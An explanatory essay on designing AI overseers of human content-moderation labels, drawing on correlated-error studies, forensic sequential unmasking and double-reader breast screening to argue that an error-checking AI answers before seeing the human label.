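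### When the AI makes the same mistakes

Now suppose the AI is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but wrong on 65 percent of the posts the moderator gets wrong. It then catches only 35 percent of her errors, even without seeing her labels.

| Result when the AI answers without seeing the label | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels caught, out of 200 | 140 | 70 |
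| Correct labels questioned, out of 800 | 240 | 170 |
| Chance that the label is right if the AI agrees | 90% | 83% |
| Chance that the label is right if the AI disagrees | 63% | 71% |

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a somewhat smaller overlap than this between people and AI models that were trying to spot synthetic images in legal evidence. The correlation between a person being right and a model being right on the same image was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.38 in the example. With the example's accuracies, a correlation in that range would let the AI catch 39 to 46 percent of the moderator's errors. The correlations between models were much higher, at 0.66 to 0.84. If the first label came from another AI and the correlation were 0.66, the overseer would catch only about 10 percent of that AI's errors.

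Adding more AI overseers therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges and calculated that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Choosing better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

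Repeated checks can even make a supervisor almost certain of a wrong label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, model reviewers who each say whether an existing label is correct, and who may all share a bias toward it. Suppose each reviewer is right 70 percent of the time without the bias, but approves a wrong label 70 percent of the time with it. If seven of ten reviews are favorable, a supervisor who starts out 80 percent sure of the label and treats the reviews as independent will become over 99 percent sure. If the bias is present half the time, the supervisor should be only about 81 percent sure. More reviews of the same kind won't settle the matter, because reviewers with the bias approve a wrong label as often as reviewers without it approve a correct one.

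Asking someone to label the post from scratch can help only if the bias affects new labels differently from reviews. If a joke misleads everyone who reads the post, a new labeler will make the same mistake.

### Why hiding the label isn't enough

An AI that isn't shown a human label may still have learned to predict it. Suppose a company trains an AI on many of its moderators' past labels, 80 percent of which are right. If the moderators' mistakes are random, so that they judge every kind of post correctly 80 percent of the time, the AI can learn the more common answer for each kind. That answer is right, so the AI could catch nearly all of their mistakes. But if the moderators always misjudge one kind of post that makes up a fifth of the total, such as posts with a particular coded slur, the AI learns the wrong answer for those posts and catches none of the mistakes, whether or not it sees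 the label.

Real labels probably fall between these extremes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labeling errors as partly systematic and divides them into components due to the item, the labeler and the circumstances. A model that has never seen the company's labels may still have learned the same mistakes from similar labels elsewhere or from ordinary human writing.

To find shared mistakes, a company needs some posts whose correct labels it has established another way. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this. A second moderator's opinion may not be good enough. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates between human raters of only 63 and 66 percent on two well-known collections of comparisons. An expert panel or the results of careful appeals would be safer.

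The company also has to compare errors post by post. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much of a model's error comes from task difficulty by multiplying the model's error rate by the human share of the two error rates combined. If the moderator's error rate is 20 percent and the AI's is 30 percent, this attributes 12 of the AI's 30 percentage points to difficulty. The result is the same for both columns of the table above, so the company can't use it to tell whether the moderator and the AI make mistakes on the same posts.

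### The fingerprint examiner who knows the DNA result

Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether an examiner should know what others have found. Suppose a fingerprint examiner has a blurred print from a crime scene and learns that DNA taken from the same print matches the suspect. DNA analysis is usually more reliable, so an examiner who takes it into account will be right more often. But a judge who hears both the DNA and fingerprint reports and treats them as independent will count the DNA evidence twice.

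Forensic scientists call this the criminalist's paradox. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) use it in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* to challenge the rule that one should always reason from all the relevant evidence. They quote Jeff Kukucka's point that an untrained person could be fairly accurate by copying the DNA result, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert. Similarly, the AI that repeats the moderator's label is 80 percent accurate but adds no information.

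Many forensic scientists therefore favor sequential unmasking, in which the laboratory hides information from the examiner until the analysis requires it. The examiner may know what surface the print came from, because the surface affects how the print looks no matter who left it, but not whether the suspect confessed. An AI overseer could similarly see the conversation around a post but not the moderator's decision. The case for hiding such information is clearer than the evidence that it harms trial verdicts. Sikorski and Gebharter acknowledge that nobody has tested for this harm directly in real trials, though a simulation supports the concern.

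Hiding too much information can also cause errors. The Open University's *CSI*, an article on bias in forensic work, describes a case in which examiners who lacked context missed blood samples that proved crucial. One solution is a case manager who knows the whole case and passes on only what each examiner needs. A separate AI could do this for an overseer by removing the verdict from a moderator's notes but keeping the facts, for example that a threatening line is a song lyric.

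### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening provides much better data, because many countries have two people read each mammogram and doctors later learn which women had cancer. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers, who could not see the first decision, found another 82 but also recalled 612 more women for tests.

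*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records for 1.1 million women to compare second readers in England who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7 percent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing that decision made no difference.

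The extra agreement matters because a third reader or a group reviews the case when the first two readers disagree, but usually not when both recall the woman. Where the second reader couldn't see the first decision, 22.1 percent of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent elsewhere, and the program found about the same share of cancers. Blinding may not have caused all of this improvement. First readers at the centers that used it also recalled fewer women, so those centers may have differed in other ways.

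The benefit of independence depends on what happens after a disagreement. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch program that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. In that program, hiding the first reader's decision from the second raised the share of cancers found from 76 to 83 percent but also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

The same issue arises with AI readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second human reader with an AI for 45,602 past screenings. The number of routine human readings halved, but cases needing arbitration rose by 53 percent. Before arbitration, at least one reader in the human-AI pair had flagged 32 percent of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screenings, compared with 15 percent for two humans. After human arbitration, these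 figures fell to 9 percent for the human-AI pair and 6 percent for two humans.

The AI caught many cancers that people had missed, but human arbitrators then dismissed most of them. Some of the dismissals were understandable. Of all the cancers that the AI correctly flagged and arbitrators overruled, 84 had a known location, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. A company that asks moderators to resolve disagreements between an AI overseer and human labels could lose correct flags in the same way.

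### Answering before seeing the label

Several procedures let a company keep the AI's independent answer while still using what the moderator knows. They differ in cost and in how much they reveal.

| Procedure | AI runs per post | Does it reveal the AI's own reading? | Can the AI use the moderator's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the label and ask for one answer | 1 | Not if the label outweighs it | Yes |
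| Hide the label | 1 | Yes | No |
| Hide the label, then show it | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the label and ask for a probability | 1 | Yes, if the AI weighs the label consistently | Yes |
| Show the label and the moderator's record | 1 | Only where the record is weak enough | Yes |
| Hide the label on a random tenth of posts | 1 | On a tenth of posts | On the rest |

The safest method is to get the AI's answer without the label, save it, and then show the AI the label and ask for a final judgment. Telling the AI to ignore the label isn't enough, because in the clinical trial GPT-4's "independent" analysis repeated the clinicians' diagnoses. A company has an advantage over a hospital because it can show one copy of the model the post alone and another copy the post with the label, whereas a radiologist can't forget a colleague's opinion.

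de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a procedure of this kind in a working clinic. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and the AI's opinion stayed hidden until they had finished. The AI wanted to recall 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. People looked again at these cases, usually for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers among the 10,889 women, so the extra step raised the total by about 10 percent.

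Researchers already use AI models to recheck labels blind. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), GPT-6-sol judged 1,085 items again without seeing the original labels. In a second check, an AI proposed the cause of each of 200 failures, also without seeing the original label, and the author then reviewed the proposals and accepted all of them. This check was weaker because the author's judgments were not independent of the AI's.

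In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) warns that people who review an AI's proposals tend to approve them, and recommends that they form their own view first. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this, and the AI's answers still helped them find examples they had overlooked. But Dietz also notes that people working without help get tired and inconsistent, so working independently has a drawback for them too.

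The main burden on the company is the time people spend on false alarms. In the worked example, the AI flags 30 percent of correct labels as possibly wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses AI checks to decide which items in two logic datasets people should relabel. Its method relies on models rarely flagging correct labels, and it recommends testing that assumption on a small sample before using the method elsewhere.

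### Probabilities, records and hidden samples

Asking for a probability needs only one run, but the numbers may be poorly calibrated. If the AI believes the moderator is right 95 percent of the time instead of 80, it will report 98 percent when it agrees with her and 89 percent when it doesn't. A company that reviews every post below 80 percent will then find no errors. It could still find them by reviewing the posts with the lowest probabilities, if the gap between the two groups is larger than the random variation in the AI's answers.

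Telling the AI how often the moderator is right addresses that overestimate, though the medical tests suggest that models respond too weakly to such information. An AI that knows she is right 80 percent of the time still has good reason to repeat her label. A record broken down by type of post would help more. If she is right about only 60 percent of sarcastic posts and the AI is still right about 70 percent, the AI should keep its own answer on those posts and would catch some of her mistakes.

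A company should be more careful about telling an AI overseer how many errors it expects. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage in which GPT-4o found one error when the prompt gave no number and exactly six when it said there were six. On another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from finding eleven errors to finding two when the prompt said there were two. These are selected cases, but they show that a stated expectation can influence an overseer even when the human label is hidden.

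Hiding the moderator's label on a random share of posts makes it possible to measure how much the AI defers to it. If the AI disagrees with the moderator on 38 percent of posts when the label is hidden and 19 percent when it is visible, seeing the label removes half of its disagreements. With 1,000 hidden labels, the 38 percent figure would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Because the hidden labels are chosen at random, the comparison avoids the differences between centers that complicate the English screening data.

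If the AI rarely disagrees with the moderator on the hidden posts, either both are very accurate or they share mistakes, since the AI can't defer to a label it hasn't seen. Trusted examples can show which is true. They can also show whether the lost disagreements were mostly false alarms or mostly good corrections, like those that a visible label blocked in the tests of AI judges.

### Letting the less accurate judge go first

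As in the moderators' queue, letting the better-informed judge answer last can help. In the worked example, the AI could answer first and the moderator could see its answer before labeling the post. Her own reading is worth 2 bits and the AI's answer 1.22, so she should keep her label whether or not the AI agrees. The final decision is still right 80 percent of the time, but the supervisor can now see both readings and tell which posts are doubtful.

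Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, find that when two experts want to look well informed and the two answers start out equally likely, having the weaker expert speak first reveals both opinions. If the stronger expert speaks first, the weaker one's opinion stays hidden, although the best decision is the same in either order.

An AI overseer should weigh a human label by the person's accuracy, whatever their rank. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, its reading would provide 3.2 bits of evidence, and it should keep that reading even after seeing the moderator's label. Having the moderator go first, as is usual, would then lose nothing, and a rational overseer would catch 90 percent of her errors if its mistakes were independent of hers.

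People seem to defer more to senior colleagues. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screenings and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. It found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. However, the researchers could not tell which readers had looked at the first opinion, and the study had only 11 readers.

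The rule can fail in larger groups. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with four experts who are right about 63, 64, 74 and 83 percent of the time. Suppose the first three read a post as a violation and the best one reads it as acceptable. The evidence favors a violation, by 8.3 to 5. But if they speak from worst to best, the third expert would agree with the first two however she read the post, so her answer adds no information. The fourth expert's reading then outweighs the first two, by 5 to 3, and the group wrongly decides that the post is acceptable. Letting the best expert speak third solves the problem, because the remaining expert's opinion then decides the outcome. With five or more experts of similar ability, there may be no order that always works.

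When everyone answers without seeing the others' answers, each answer reveals that person's or AI's own reading if both answers are equally likely at the start, but it may not otherwise. If 75 percent of posts are acceptable, an AI whose reading is right 70 percent of the time should answer "acceptable" every time, even with the label hidden, because the base rate outweighs its reading. If it first sees the moderator answer "violates the rules", the chance that the post is acceptable falls to 43 percent, and the AI should then follow its own reading. In this example, showing the label reveals the AI's reading on exactly the posts where that reading could change the decision. Asking the AI for a probability would also reveal its reading, without showing it the label.

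### Deciding and checking are different jobs

The best argument for showing the AI a moderator's label is that she may have information it lacks. She may recognize local slang or remember the user's earlier posts. Expert notes similarly supplied diagnoses that models had missed. In the clinic that hid the AI's opinion, readers dismissed 1,290 of its flags, just over half of them because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. An overseer given only the current image could not make that comparison.

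An AI that makes the final decision should see the label, the reasons for it and the moderator's record. Sikorski and Gebharter reach the same conclusion about judges, who should consider all the evidence even though each forensic examiner should not. If nobody will use the AI's answer as a second opinion, the AI does no harm by repeating a correct label.

An AI whose job is to find errors should answer before it sees the label, and the company should judge it by how many wrong labels it catches and how many correct ones it questions. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because the AI that repeats every label scores 80 percent, while the one that catches 140 errors scores 70 percent. Hiding the label is better than training the AI to defer less, which can also make a model reject good corrections.

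A company that needs both an independent check and a final decision can use separate runs of the same model. It can give the deciding run both the label and the checking run's answer, but it also has to state that the checking run didn't have the label. Without that information, the deciding run can't determine whether agreement between the label and the answer justifies 90 percent confidence or 80. Anyone who reads the final decision needs to know that the deciding run had the label.
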